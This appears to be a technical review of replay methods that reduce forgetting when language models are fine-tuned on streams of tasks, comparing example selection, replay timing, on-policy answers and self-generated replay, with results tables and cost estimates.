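On a stream of 15 short classification tasks, replay with ten stored examples per task scored about four points below joint training. At that size, careful selection did no better than random sampling. With 100 examples per task, careful selection added about two points. Better timing of replay improves results by up to about two points in most tests. These methods can cut the number of stored examples several-fold, but they save only a few megabytes of text and usually require extra computing.

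Using a replay buffer involves three separate decisions: which examples to store, which of them to replay and with what answers, and when to replay them.

### Storing the least likely examples

SuRe, the method of Hazard and colleagues, stores the examples that the model finds least likely. It gives each example z, a sequence of n tokens, a score called surprise:

$$s(z) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

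This is the cross-entropy loss averaged over the sequence. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the surprise is (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.03. Dividing by n keeps long examples from scoring higher just because they are long. When Hazard and colleagues used the sum instead, accuracy on the 15 tasks fell from 74.2% to 72.8%.

SuRe fills the buffer as follows:

1. Run the model over every example of the task and compute its surprise.
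2. Divide the buffer's total size equally among the tasks seen so far, whatever the size of their datasets.
3. Keep each task's most surprising examples, up to its share.
4. During later tasks, draw replay examples at random from the buffer.

Surprising examples tend to have large gradients. Hazard and colleagues argue that the model already handles most other examples well, so replaying them changes little. Mislabelled or garbled examples are surprising too, which weakens the argument. Hazard and colleagues describe an earlier method, InfoRS, that also checks whether an example is learnable and discards it if not, but SuRe has no such check.

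SuRe's stronger version also keeps two copies of the LoRA adapter. Training updates only the fast copy. After each step, the slow copy moves a little towards it:

$$\theta_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{slow}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{fast}}$$

With β = 0.995, the slow copy moves 0.5% of the way toward the model being trained at each step, so it averages over roughly the last 200 steps. The owner uses the slow copy to answer questions. Changes that one task makes and the next one reverses largely cancel out in the average.

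The right β depends on the length of the stream. With 1,000 examples per task and 64 per step, the 15 tasks take only about 240 steps. At β = 0.999, the untrained starting point would still have 79% of the weight in the slow copy at the end, which probably explains why accuracy fell from 75.8% to 58.1%. The paper's mathematical case for averaging is weaker than its experiments. In the paper's argument, a larger β reduces the effect of noise in training, but the noise term in its bound is multiplied by 1/(1 − β), which grows with β.

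Hazard and colleagues varied the buffer size on the 15-task stream, replaying one example for every four new ones. "Online" storage uses reservoir sampling, and the other columns use equal quotas, filled after each task.

| Examples stored | Random, online (%) | Random, equal quotas (%) | Random, quotas and averaging (%) | SuRe with averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 72.1 |
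| 300 | 70.6 | 72.3 | 73.8 | 74.6 |
| 500 | 69.1 | 72.4 | 73.9 | 75.0 |
| 1,500 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |

Making the buffer ten times larger improved random online storage by only 0.9 points, but improved SuRe with averaging by 3.9. At 1,500 examples, SuRe with averaging led online storage by 5.3 points. Equal quotas account for 2.3 of those points, averaging for 0.9, and the choice of surprising examples for 2.0. At 150 examples, surprising examples did 0.4 points worse than random ones. Ten unusual examples may represent a task poorly, and Mahdaviyeh and colleagues found that replay can do harm in that situation.

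The replay ratio mattered more than the size of the buffer. With 300 stored examples, accuracy changed as follows:

| Replay ratio | Random, online (%) | Random, quotas and averaging (%) | SuRe with averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 71.0 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| 1:4 | 70.6 | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| 1:8 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 72.7 |
| 1:16 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 69.4 |

At 1:16, the model replays about 62 examples per task, or four or five from each earlier task by the end of the stream. SuRe with averaging lost 6.7 points between 1:2 and 1:16, more than random online storage did, but still scored higher. The same setting, 300 examples at 1:4, scored 74.6% in one sweep and 75.0% in the other, so differences of half a point mean little.

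### Why earlier studies rejected surprise

Two earlier studies had found that storing surprising examples works badly. Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, trained agents to drive through five kinds of simulated intersection, one after another. They measured surprise as the error in the agent's prediction of future reward. They also tried storing experiences with high rewards, experiences that covered as many situations as possible, and a random sample of all experiences so far. The random sample worked best in all their test domains, which included a navigation game and handwritten digits. Covering many situations helped in one case, where the tasks that received less training mattered more.

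Araujo, Balabin and colleagues (2022), in *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?*, compared seven storage rules on BERT. They used the text classification stream and the 1:100 replay ratio of de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, with a buffer that had room for 10% of the data. These are the averages over four task orders:

| Storage rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
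| Reservoir sampling | 71.0 |
| Random share of each task | 70.3 |
| Smallest margin between the top two classes | 69.7 |
| Equal space per class, latest examples | 69.5 |
| Highest loss | 63.7 |
| Closest to the class average | 61.6 |
| Surprise (rise in the uncertainty of predictions) | 60.9 |

On a stream of question-answering datasets, the seven rules finished within 2.4 points of one another, and surprise tied with reservoir sampling.

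The main difference between SuRe and the two earlier studies is probably SuRe's quota for each task. In the earlier studies, examples from all tasks competed for the same places in the buffer. A model has a high loss on a task it has just started, so the newest examples score as surprising and push out older ones. Araujo and colleagues found this skew towards recent tasks, and forgetting was generally worst for the tasks with the fewest stored examples. The disadvantage of selecting by surprise disappeared when the buffer could hold 50% to 70% of the data. SuRe prevents the skew because each task's examples compete only with one another.

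Quotas are not the whole explanation. Hazard and colleagues also tested a version of SuRe that scores only the label instead of the whole sequence. It reached 61.2% on the 15 tasks, well below the 69.1% of ordinary reservoir replay. A label is a word or two, so this score probably fills the buffer with examples from a few hard classes and leaves others out. The highest-loss rule in the BERT study also scored only the label, because that study trained BERT as a classifier. The earlier failures may therefore combine an uneven buffer with a poor measure of surprise. Neither group tested SuRe's score without quotas, or the earlier scores with them, so the size of each effect is unknown.

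The dispute is also over a small difference, since SuRe beats an equally informed random buffer by at most about two points in these sweeps. In a small test of continued pretraining on five scientific and academic domains, surprising examples did no better than random ones. The much larger gap on Llama 3.1 8B was between SuRe and plain replay, so part of it may come from the quotas. On that model, averaging lowered SuRe's score on the 15 tasks from 68.5% to 67.0% but raised it on the four-task stream from 72.3% to 76.0%.

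### Choosing what to replay

Even with plenty of stored examples, a developer still has to choose which to replay. *InsCL* (2024) uses the similarity between tasks' instructions to decide how much to replay from each earlier task. This is plausible because a new task is unlikely to disturb all earlier ones equally.

Similarity alone can be a poor guide to which examples to replay. In *CAMR*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a stream of facts from Wikidata and replayed several old facts with each new one. Replaying the most similar facts gave much lower accuracy than replaying random ones, probably because most of the old facts were then never replayed.

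| Old facts replayed per new fact | Most similar (%) | Random (%) | CAMR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| 16 | 88.0 | 97.5 | 98.1 |

CAMR mixes the two and adds a rule for facts that have changed. If a company appoints a new chief executive, replaying the old answer trains the model to give the wrong name. CAMR stores each fact under its subject and relation. When a trusted update replaces the value, CAMR archives the old fact and never replays it. It also excludes from replay any stored fact that conflicts with the one the model is learning.

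For each new example, a small network then chooses one of three actions:

- Train on the example together with randomly chosen old ones.
- Train on it together with a mixture of related and random old ones.
- Skip it, if it duplicates a stored example that the model already answers correctly, and replay only old ones.

The network learns from feedback on how much each action improved the new and old answers and how much training it took. When Yang and colleagues forced CAMR to always take the first action, scores on four tasks from TRACE fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

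In the table above, CAMR beats random replay on the original questions by only 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6 points. Its lead was larger after 100,000 facts, when it answered 92.9% of the original questions correctly, against 89.1% for random replay. It was also ahead on a stream of finance, maths, coding and summarising tasks.

The evidence for excluding outdated facts is weaker. On a stream of 36,000 updates, 3,600 of which replaced an earlier fact, random replay and CAMR both had a final success rate of 99.3% on replacements. CAMR led by 1.3 points on reworded questions. None of the reported ablations removes only the rule against outdated facts, so the rule's own contribution is unclear. The main argument for it is common sense, since a correct training set should not contain answers that are no longer true.

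### Replaying the model's own answers

An owner can also keep the old prompts but change the answers. On-Policy Replay (OPR), the method of Chen, Zhu and colleagues, works as follows after each task:

1. The current model writes one answer to each stored prompt from earlier tasks.
2. A scorer rates the answers, using the same measure as the task's own test.
3. The best answers, divided equally among the old tasks, become the replay data for the next task.

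A dataset's reference answer may use wording that the model is very unlikely to generate. Training on it then changes the weights even if the model can still do the task. The model's own good answers already have a high probability, so training on them produces small gradients at first and corrects the model only when it starts to drift away from them.

On the eight TRACE tasks, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OPR helped most when there was little replay:

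| Replayed examples, as a share of the new task's data | Ordinary replay: final average | OPR: final average | Ordinary replay: backward transfer | OPR: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.6 | 65.5 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2% | 63.7 | 65.6 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| 5% | 64.5 | 65.8 | −3.5 | −1.4 |
| 10% | 66.1 | 65.9 | −1.4 | −0.7 |

OPR with 1% replay did better than ordinary replay with 5%. At 10%, it still forgot less but no longer had a higher final average. At 1%, the gain in the final average was 2.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 3.6 on Llama 3.1 8B.

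The replayed answers have to be good. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues replayed the model's low-scoring answers instead, at 10%, backward transfer fell to −3.5, worse than with ordinary replay. They also tried a scorer that needs no reference answers and ranks answers by the average probability the model gives each token. Overall, it came close to the main version (65.1 against 65.5 at 1%), but on one arithmetic task it scored 59.6, against 65.0 for ordinary replay, because the model was sometimes confident in wrong answers.

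The 1% limit applies to replay rather than storage. OPR has to store more prompts than it replays because it discards the weaker answers, and its main version also needs the reference answers for scoring. OPR makes a small amount of replay more effective, but it may not shrink the buffer.

### Spacing the replays

The remaining decision is when to replay. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described how people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, which is why many learners review material at growing intervals. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-0.6B. The loss on old tasks rose by 0.0023 per step in the first 60 steps of a new task, but by only 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300.

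FOREVER therefore replays often at the start of each task and less often later. It measures time by how far the weights have moved, because a step with large updates can do more damage than a step with small ones:

1. After each step, measure the distance between the new and old values of the trainable weights, and add it to a running total.
2. Call the total after the first 24 steps one "day".
3. Replay the buffer when the total reaches 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 days.
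4. Reset the total when the next task begins.

If the weights move a distance of 1.2 in the first 24 steps, the replays come at distances of 1.2, 2.4, 4.8, 8.4 and so on. Each replay also penalises movement away from the weights saved at the end of the previous task, more strongly when the weights have been changing quickly.

Feng and colleagues tested FOREVER while storing 2% of each task's data, or 20 examples. With Qwen3-0.6B, it scored 72.9 on a short stream of text classification tasks, compared with 65.1 for replay at fixed intervals and 77.4 for joint training. In the same order, the scores were 69.4, 64.5 and 77.8 on a stream of 15 tasks, and 42.1, 34.7 and 48.2 on a stream of 15 text generation tasks.

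Less than half of that lead over fixed replay comes from the schedule. In a controlled test on one order of the text generation tasks, with the same amount of replay and the same penalty, growing intervals scored 42.5 and equal intervals 40.9. Removing the penalty had a larger effect, lowering the score to 39.9. Intervals that shrank during the task did worst, at 37.2. Doubling the interval each time scored 42.3, so the exact sequence of growing intervals hardly matters.

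Timing replay by training steps instead of weight changes lowered the score from 42.5 to 41.3. The two methods often give similar timings. When timed by weight changes, the seven-day replay came between steps 140 and 180, depending on the task. Counting 24 steps as a day would put it at step 168.

MSSR, the method of Lu and colleagues, lengthens the intervals with a formula. If Δₖ is the k-th interval between replays, the next one is

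$$\Delta_{k+1} = \Delta_k\,\left(1 + \eta\,e^{-\rho k}\right)$$

where η sets how fast the intervals grow and ρ how soon the growth tapers off. With η = 1, ρ = 0.5 and a first interval of 100 steps, the next ones are about 161, 220, 269 and 305 steps, and they level off below 400. MSSR also reduces the share of old examples in each batch over time. A second component estimates how well the model remembers each stored example, from its loss and the time since its last replay, and replays the weakest more often.

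Lu and colleagues tested two streams of tasks. One has three tasks and runs from general instructions to competition mathematics, and the other has 11 and runs from news classification to five levels of mathematics problems. The table shows the effect of MSSR's schedule alone, and of FOREVER's growing intervals in the controlled test. Scores for the three-task stream are averaged over three benchmarks, and scores for the 11-task stream are averaged over all 11 tasks.

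| Test | Fixed intervals | Growing intervals | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOREVER, 15 tasks, Qwen3-0.6B | 40.9 | 42.5 | 1.6 |
| MSSR, 3 tasks, Mistral 7B | 49.2 | 49.6 | 0.4 |
| MSSR, 3 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 53.2 | 0.2 |
| MSSR, 3 tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8 | 54.3 | 1.5 |
| MSSR, 11 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 70.0 | 1.4 |
| MSSR, 11 tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6 | 72.6 | 1.9 |

The schedule's gains on the 11-task stream come largely from one science test, ARC, where it added 10 to 11 points. Full MSSR, which also chooses the examples, scored 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than fixed replay on the three-task stream. On the 11-task stream, it scored 3.5 points higher with Llama and 4.4 points higher with Qwen.

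Other results in the MSSR paper are hard to use because its tables give different figures for similar comparisons. Fixed intervals reach 84.6% and the best growing sequence 89.1% in one table, but 76.1% and 78.5% in another. Increasing the buffer from 512 to 4,096 examples raises retention by 18 points in a third table and by 8 in a fourth. The direction of each effect is consistent, but these results don't establish how large a buffer MSSR needs.

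### What better choices save, and what they require

The buffer can be much smaller, measured in examples. On the 15-task stream, a random buffer of 150 examples with equal quotas and averaging scored 72.5%, while an online buffer ten times as large scored 70.7%. FOREVER with 2% of the old data matched VBM with 5%. VBM is a similar method that spaces its replays by training steps.

The savings are small in bytes. At 2 KB per example, cutting the buffer from 1,500 examples to 150 saves 2.7 MB. The slow adapter that helps make this possible has about 2.4 million parameters for T5-Large, the model in these tests, and takes up 4.7 MB at 16 bits. The adapter's size does not grow with the number of tasks, so the savings would exceed it on a longer stream. But a buffer that keeps ten examples per task still grows with the stream. CAMR doesn't reduce storage, because it keeps every example and adds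 a numerical summary of each for searching. The summary typically takes about 3 KB, more than the text of most facts.

Selection also takes computing that could go to more replay. SuRe needs an extra run of the model over each new dataset. Training on an example takes roughly as much computing as three such runs, so SuRe at a ratio of 1:4 uses slightly more than random replay at 1:2. With equal quotas, averaging and 300 stored examples, SuRe scored 75.0% and random replay 74.8%. Without averaging, SuRe scored 73.0% and random replay 73.4%. For about the same computing, choosing surprising examples was about as good as replaying more random ones, which fits what Prabhu and colleagues found for images.

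Improving the timing of replay takes less compute than OPR, which has to generate an answer to every candidate prompt after each task. This can take a lot of compute if the answers are long. MSSR took 3% to 5% longer than fixed replay. FOREVER took 8% longer than a simple mixture of old and new data on the smallest model and 25% longer on a model with 13 billion weights. FOREVER also needs a saved copy of the trainable weights, which is small for an adapter but as large as the model if all the weights are trainable.

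Several of these methods also require knowing where one task ends and the next begins. SuRe uses these boundaries to set its quotas, OPR to refresh its answers and FOREVER to restart its clock. A company that starts a separate training run for each task already knows the boundaries, but a system that learns continuously from user requests would have to detect changes in the data or fall back on reservoir sampling. CAMR can work without task boundaries, but to recognise an outdated fact it needs records that identify what each fact is about and a trustworthy signal that the answer has changed.

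## Can the model generate its own replay examples?

A language model can generate replay examples good enough to prevent most forgetting when it learns one or a few new tasks, but they work much less well over long sequences of tasks. In tests with 100 tasks, models that relied only on generated examples had a final average accuracy of 4% to 13%. The method keeps no examples between tasks, but it has to generate new ones for every task, and it cannot protect knowledge that the model fails to reproduce in those examples.

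### The procedure

Drawing tokens from a language model one at a time, according to its predicted probabilities, produces text that resembles its training data. Self-generated replay uses this each time a new task arrives:

1. Freeze a copy of the current model.
2. Give the copy a start token and let it generate complete examples.
3. Train the model on the new task's data and the generated examples together, often with a KL penalty that keeps its predictions on the generated examples close to those of the frozen copy.
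4. Delete the generated examples and the copy.

The copy has to generate prompts as well as responses. Fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the responses, so the model may never learn to write prompts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, train on the whole text of each example, with the same special token in front. They do this because questions and answers can be hard to separate in practice, but it also lets the model learn to generate both.

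In 2017, Shin and colleagues' Deep Generative Replay used one network to generate examples of old tasks and another to solve the tasks. In 2019, LAMOL used a single language model for both. It formats each training example as a question to answer and as text to generate, and minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Its developers tried a single start token for all tasks and a separate one for each task.

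In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed self-synthesized rehearsal. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) describe it in *InstructReplay* as generating synthetic instructions, refining them and training on the refined outputs. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) object in *Forgetting in Language Models* that such methods often depend on stored examples, on prompts, or on the model's ability to imitate examples in its prompt, an ability small models may lack.

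In *Self-generated Replay Memories for Continual Neural Machine Translation*, Resta and Bacciu (2024) applied the idea to a translation model that learned several language pairs in turn. After each stage, the model wrote sentences in the target language and translated them into the source language. They removed duplicates and any sentence with two or more misspelled words, then kept a sample of the generated pairs in a fixed-size buffer. The method therefore still stores data, though none comes directly from the training set. On a stream of European languages, LAMOL did worse than A-GEM, which stores real examples. Resta and Bacciu suspect that translation is hard for LAMOL because the answers are long.

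### Tests on a few tasks

Marek and colleagues trained a model with two million weights on four tasks in a row: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Each example was a short string of tokens that began with the task's name. With ordinary training, the model lost all its accuracy on each task as it learned the next ones, but it lost none when it also trained on replay examples it had generated itself.

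This is an easy case for the method. The examples are short and follow strict rules, so the model can reproduce them almost perfectly, and there are only three old tasks to remember by the end.

In a second experiment, Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the general text. A KL penalty on replay data reduced forgetting the most, and it worked about as well on the model's own samples as on the real pretraining text. With LoRA, the model learned less mathematics than with full fine-tuning and still forgot more.

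Replay also shortened training. A low learning rate (the size of each weight update) reduces forgetting, but the model then needs proportionally more steps to learn the new data. With replay examples mixed into each batch, models could train at a high learning rate and reach the same loss on the new data much sooner, with little forgetting.

### Why a KL penalty works better

An owner can train on generated examples with the usual next-token loss, which treats each generated token as the right answer. They can also use the KL penalty, which compares the model's probabilities for every possible token with those of the frozen copy.

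Let p₀(x) be the probability that the frozen copy generates a text x, and p_θ(x) the probability that the model in training gives to the same text. The KL divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}\big[\log p_0(x) - \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

where the expectation is an average over texts that the frozen copy generates. The first term doesn't depend on the weights θ, because the copy is frozen, so

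$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

The remaining term is the next-token loss on generated text, so the two objectives have the same gradient on average. The gradient of the next-token loss is noisier.

Suppose the frozen copy gives the next token a 70% chance of being A and a 30% chance of being B, and the model in training still predicts the same probabilities, so nothing needs correcting. The table shows how each loss would change the model's scores for the two tokens, before multiplying by the learning rate.

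| Loss | Change to A's score | Change to B's score |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token loss, if the copy generated A (70%) | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Next-token loss, if the copy generated B (30%) | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Next-token loss, average | 0 | 0 |

The next-token loss moves the scores at every step, and later samples have to cancel the resulting noise. With few replayed examples per step, much of that noise remains. Marek and colleagues used a default replay ratio of 1:4 and attribute the KL penalty's advantage to small batches and noisier gradients.

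The next-token loss and the KL penalty are equivalent on average only when the frozen copy generated the text. On text from another source, the next-token loss trains the model to imitate that source, while the KL penalty only discourages it from changing its old predictions.

### Sampling from an instruction-tuned model

Most models in practical use are instruction-tuned, meaning they are trained to answer a user's messages in a chat format. Marek and colleagues gave one such model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, only the token that marks the beginning of a text, to generate replay data without any prompts. It produced text that looked like pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, a passage on the origins of Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program.

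They then fine-tuned this model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and tested forgetting on three multiple-choice benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Standard fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its benchmark scores. A KL penalty almost eliminated that drop, both on the model's own samples and on the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3, which they used because Llama's is not public. Training on the OLMo data with next-token loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, probably because the model had to learn a new kind of text as well as Verilog.

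Text generated this way resembles pretraining documents, so replaying it mainly protects what the model learned in pretraining. A model fine-tuned on medical questions and then on contracts would generate few, if any, examples of either task when sampled from the start token alone. The experiment did not test this because it had only one new task.

Shi and colleagues compared different kinds of replay data. They fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models with three to four billion weights on 9,600 questions and answers about new facts in either engineering or biomedicine. Their method, InstructReplay, first has the original model answer 9,600 general instructions on mathematics, code, translation and other subjects. During fine-tuning, a KL penalty keeps the model close to the original on these saved answers, with one replayed example for each new one.

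The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and subject. "General loss" is the average drop in points on five benchmarks, and "new facts" is the gain in correct answers about the new subject.

| Replay data | Loss on the replay data | General loss | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| The new task's own answers | KL | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Samples from the start token | KL | 9.2 | 15.6 |
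| General instructions, answers from a dataset | Next-token | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| General instructions, the model's answers | Next-token | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| General instructions, the model's answers | KL | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The choice of replay data hardly affected learning and mattered mainly for forgetting. Without replay, much of the damage came from the model answering too briefly. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, its median answer shrank from 190 words to 20. Replaying samples generated from the start token recovered about two thirds of the loss on that test. These samples contain no chats, so they do little to directly preserve how the model answers users.

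With the same instructions and loss, the model's own answers did better than the dataset's. On one of the models, the dataset's answers lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by 12 to 18 points. Those answers are real data, but these models weren't trained on them, so the result doesn't show that generated examples beat a model owner's real examples from an earlier task.

The KL penalty had only a small advantage over next-token loss here. Shi and colleagues replayed 32 sequences at every step, the same number as they took from the new task, which probably averaged out much of the noise. They also used their own training settings when testing samples generated from the start token, so they did not fully test Marek and colleagues' method.

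InstructReplay's saved answers and their prompts take up only about 20 MB. This storage doesn't have to grow with the number of tasks if the model's owner only wants to protect its general abilities. Protecting the new facts through later tasks would require more examples. Shi and colleagues started every run from the original model, so they did not test a sequence of tasks.

### When the model has no room left

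Replay can't prevent forgetting in a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store two to four bits per weight. At four bits, a model with six million weights could hold about 3 MB.

They pretrained models of this size for different lengths of time and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a KL penalty to protect their English. A model that had seen 20 tokens per weight in pretraining learned Spanish without getting worse at English. A model that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight, or 100 billion in total, could not. With a weak penalty it learned Spanish but got worse at English, and with a strong penalty it kept its English but didn't learn Spanish well.

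Among models pretrained to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less. Replay reduced forgetting far more than increasing model size did, except in models near capacity.

This may matter for small commercial models, which developers sometimes train for a long time because small models are cheaper to run. Marek and colleagues report up to 60,000 training tokens per weight. But the team inferred spare capacity from model size and training length rather than measuring how much information a model held. Their capacity experiments used only models with at most 46 million weights, so it is uncertain how close any model with billions of weights is to its limit.

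### A stream of 100 tasks

The hardest test so far comes from Zhang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. They used three streams. The first randomly paired six-character keys with four-character values, the second had invented facts about fictional places and people, and the third had real trivia and exam questions that the model couldn't answer beforehand. Each task had 100 questions in the first two streams and 50 in the third. The tests reused the training questions, so they measured memory rather than generalisation.

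Before each task, the previous model generated 300 examples from the special token. The researchers trained with a KL penalty on these examples and tested two ways of using LoRA. A shared adapter keeps learning across tasks, so all the changes must fit into one small pair of matrices. A merged adapter becomes part of the model's weights after each task, and the next task starts with a new adapter.

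| Method | Random pairs (%) | Invented facts (%) | Real questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter, no replay | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Shared adapter, self-generated replay | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Merged adapters, no replay | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Merged adapters, self-generated replay | 16.6 | 32.4 | 48.2 |
| Merged adapters, replay and two further penalties | 18.5 | 41.8 | 44.3 |

The figures are final average accuracies over three runs. Of the two further penalties, one limits changes to important weights and the other limits changes to the model's predictions on the new task's data. Nearly every method learned each new task almost perfectly, so the low scores come from forgetting.

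On the invented facts, replay alone added 6.1 points and merging alone added 1.6, but using both added 31.0, far more than the sum of their separate gains. One plausible reason is that replay can only steer the model towards weight settings that suit both old and new tasks, and a single adapter has few such settings left after dozens of tasks.

Even the version with all the penalties was accurate mainly on recent tasks. On the invented facts, it scored 96% on the last ten tasks, 66% on the last 50, and 18% on the first 50. On the random pairs, all the remaining accuracy came from the last 50 tasks.

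The model also lost general abilities. The original averaged 69% on four benchmarks of mathematics and knowledge. After 100 tasks of invented facts or real questions, the versions with replay, merged adapters and a penalty on weight changes averaged 13%. The examples generated from the special token should all resemble questions and answers from the stream, so replaying them doesn't directly help the model retain mathematics or ordinary conversation. A high learning rate and ten passes over each task's data probably made the loss worse.

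### Rare tasks and copied errors

A generated buffer contains old tasks in whatever proportions the model produces them. Suppose a task makes up 0.1% of the text the model generates. The chance that 300 samples include none from that task is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. It would take about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. A task with no examples in the buffer has little protection during the next round of training, so the model may forget some of it and then generate it even less often.

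A KL penalty helps slightly because it compares the probabilities of every possible first token after the start token, including the one that begins a rare task. But it can't protect the rest of an example that the copy never generated.

Shortages of this kind were unavoidable in Zhang and colleagues' test because the model had learned 9,900 random pairs by the last task, and 300 samples could cover at most 3% of them. Rehearsing one pair doesn't help the model remember any other. The model is unlikely to have failed for lack of capacity, since four billion weights could hold far more information than the 10,000 pairs contain.

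More varied samples made the results more consistent but no better on average. Zhang and colleagues ran one method at two sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often, so its samples vary more. Average accuracy was 21.2% at temperature 0.7 and 20.8% at 1.5, but the standard deviation over three runs fell from 7.9 points to 2.1. They suggest that less varied samples concentrate on a few kinds of example, which sometimes happen to be useful.

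Giving each task its own start token would let the owner choose how many examples of each to generate. Marek and colleagues used a separate token for each dataset in the models they pretrained, because a single token would not specify which dataset to generate. Storing one extra token per task takes almost no space. But the owner must still choose, as with stored examples, between a fixed number per task and a fixed total.

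Errors also build up. Stored examples stay correct however often the model replays them, while generated examples come from a model that itself learned from earlier generated examples. If the copy has forgotten the answer to a question, or changed it, the KL penalty preserves the mistake. Losses that are too small to notice over a few tasks then become large:

| Kept at each new task | After 3 more tasks | After 10 | After 50 | After 99 |
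|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.6% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 81.7% | 36.4% | 13.5% |

A four-task experiment could hardly distinguish the first row from the second.

Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on a task of invented facts halved after six more tasks with replay alone, and after 32 with merging and all the penalties. A half-life of 32 tasks means losing about 2.1% of the remaining accuracy per task. At that constant rate, the final average after 100 tasks would be 41%, close to the 41.8% they measured. If the rate continued, the model would never retain more than about 47 tasks' worth of facts, however many it learned.

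These figures reflect several causes, including errors in the generated examples, missing examples and ordinary forgetting during training. These causes can't be separated because the study had no run with stored real examples. Replaying the same number of real examples on the same stream would show how much accuracy is lost by using generated ones.

Checking the generated samples with a tool other than the model would limit errors. Resta and Bacciu used a spellchecker on generated sentences, and other tasks could be checked by running generated code or recomputing generated sums. Resta and Bacciu also generated examples for each language pair just after the model had learned it and kept them in the buffer, so the errors in those examples could not compound with each later task.

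### Dreaming in Google's sleep framework

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, use generated data for a different purpose. Their model alternates between an active phase, in which it takes in new data, and a sleep phase, in which it receives little or none. The sleep phase has two stages:

- In memory consolidation, the model activates new weights in the parts of the network that change slowly. It then trains the enlarged network to reproduce what the smaller one knew. Part of this training uses text that the smaller network generated, which the larger one has to continue.
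- In dreaming, the model generates its own training examples and learns from them by reinforcement learning, without human supervision. Its dreams should help it rehearse new knowledge and improve skills it already has.

Dreaming focuses on recently added knowledge, whereas self-generated replay is meant to reproduce old tasks. The framework relies mainly on consolidation to prevent forgetting, because new weights can absorb new knowledge while the old ones stay stable. Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep helped in tests of learning facts, learning from few examples, handling long texts and continual learning, and that growing the network mattered for continual learning.

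Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post from 27 October 2026, presents this as a way for deployed models to keep integrating new facts. It doesn't remove the storage cost of a long stream of tasks, because it adds weights to the model. Adding 1% to a model with eight billion weights would take 160 MB at 16 bits per weight, as much as storing 100 text examples for each of 800 tasks.

### What replay costs without a buffer

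Self-generated replay needs no persistent storage for examples, but training needs the previous model. The size of that copy depends on how the owner trains. For a model with eight billion weights:

| Training method | Extra storage for the frozen copy | Tasks whose text would fit in the same space |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 16 GB | 80,000 |
| Shared rank-16 adapter | 34 MB | 170 |
| Merged adapters | None | – |

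The last column assumes 100 examples of 500 tokens per task. With merged adapters, switching off the new adapter restores the previous model, so the owner needs no separate copy of it. But merging changes the main weights, so a company with a separate stream of tasks for each customer would have to keep a 16 GB model per customer instead of one shared model and a 34 MB adapter for each.

The copy doesn't grow with the number of tasks, so the method avoids linear growth in storage. For most task streams, however, the copy takes up more space than the text it replaces would. Zhang and colleagues' 10,000 random pairs amount to about 100 KB of characters.

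The owner also has to generate every example before training on it. Zhang and colleagues generated at most 115,200 tokens per task, however many tasks had come before. Replaying 100 examples of 500 tokens from each old task would mean generating a total of about 250 million tokens over 100 tasks, and 25 billion over 1,000.

If one GPU generates 10,000 tokens per second for many examples at once and costs $2 an hour, as in the earlier estimates, generation would cost about $14 for 100 tasks and $1,400 for 1,000. That is roughly 9% of the cost of training on the same examples. A KL penalty also requires running the frozen copy on each replayed example, which takes about a third of the computing needed to train on it. Reading the same examples from a disk would cost almost nothing.

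Self-generated replay is a poor way to save storage. It is mainly useful to model owners who never had the old training data or are not allowed to keep it. Even then, the generated examples may contain personal details from that data.

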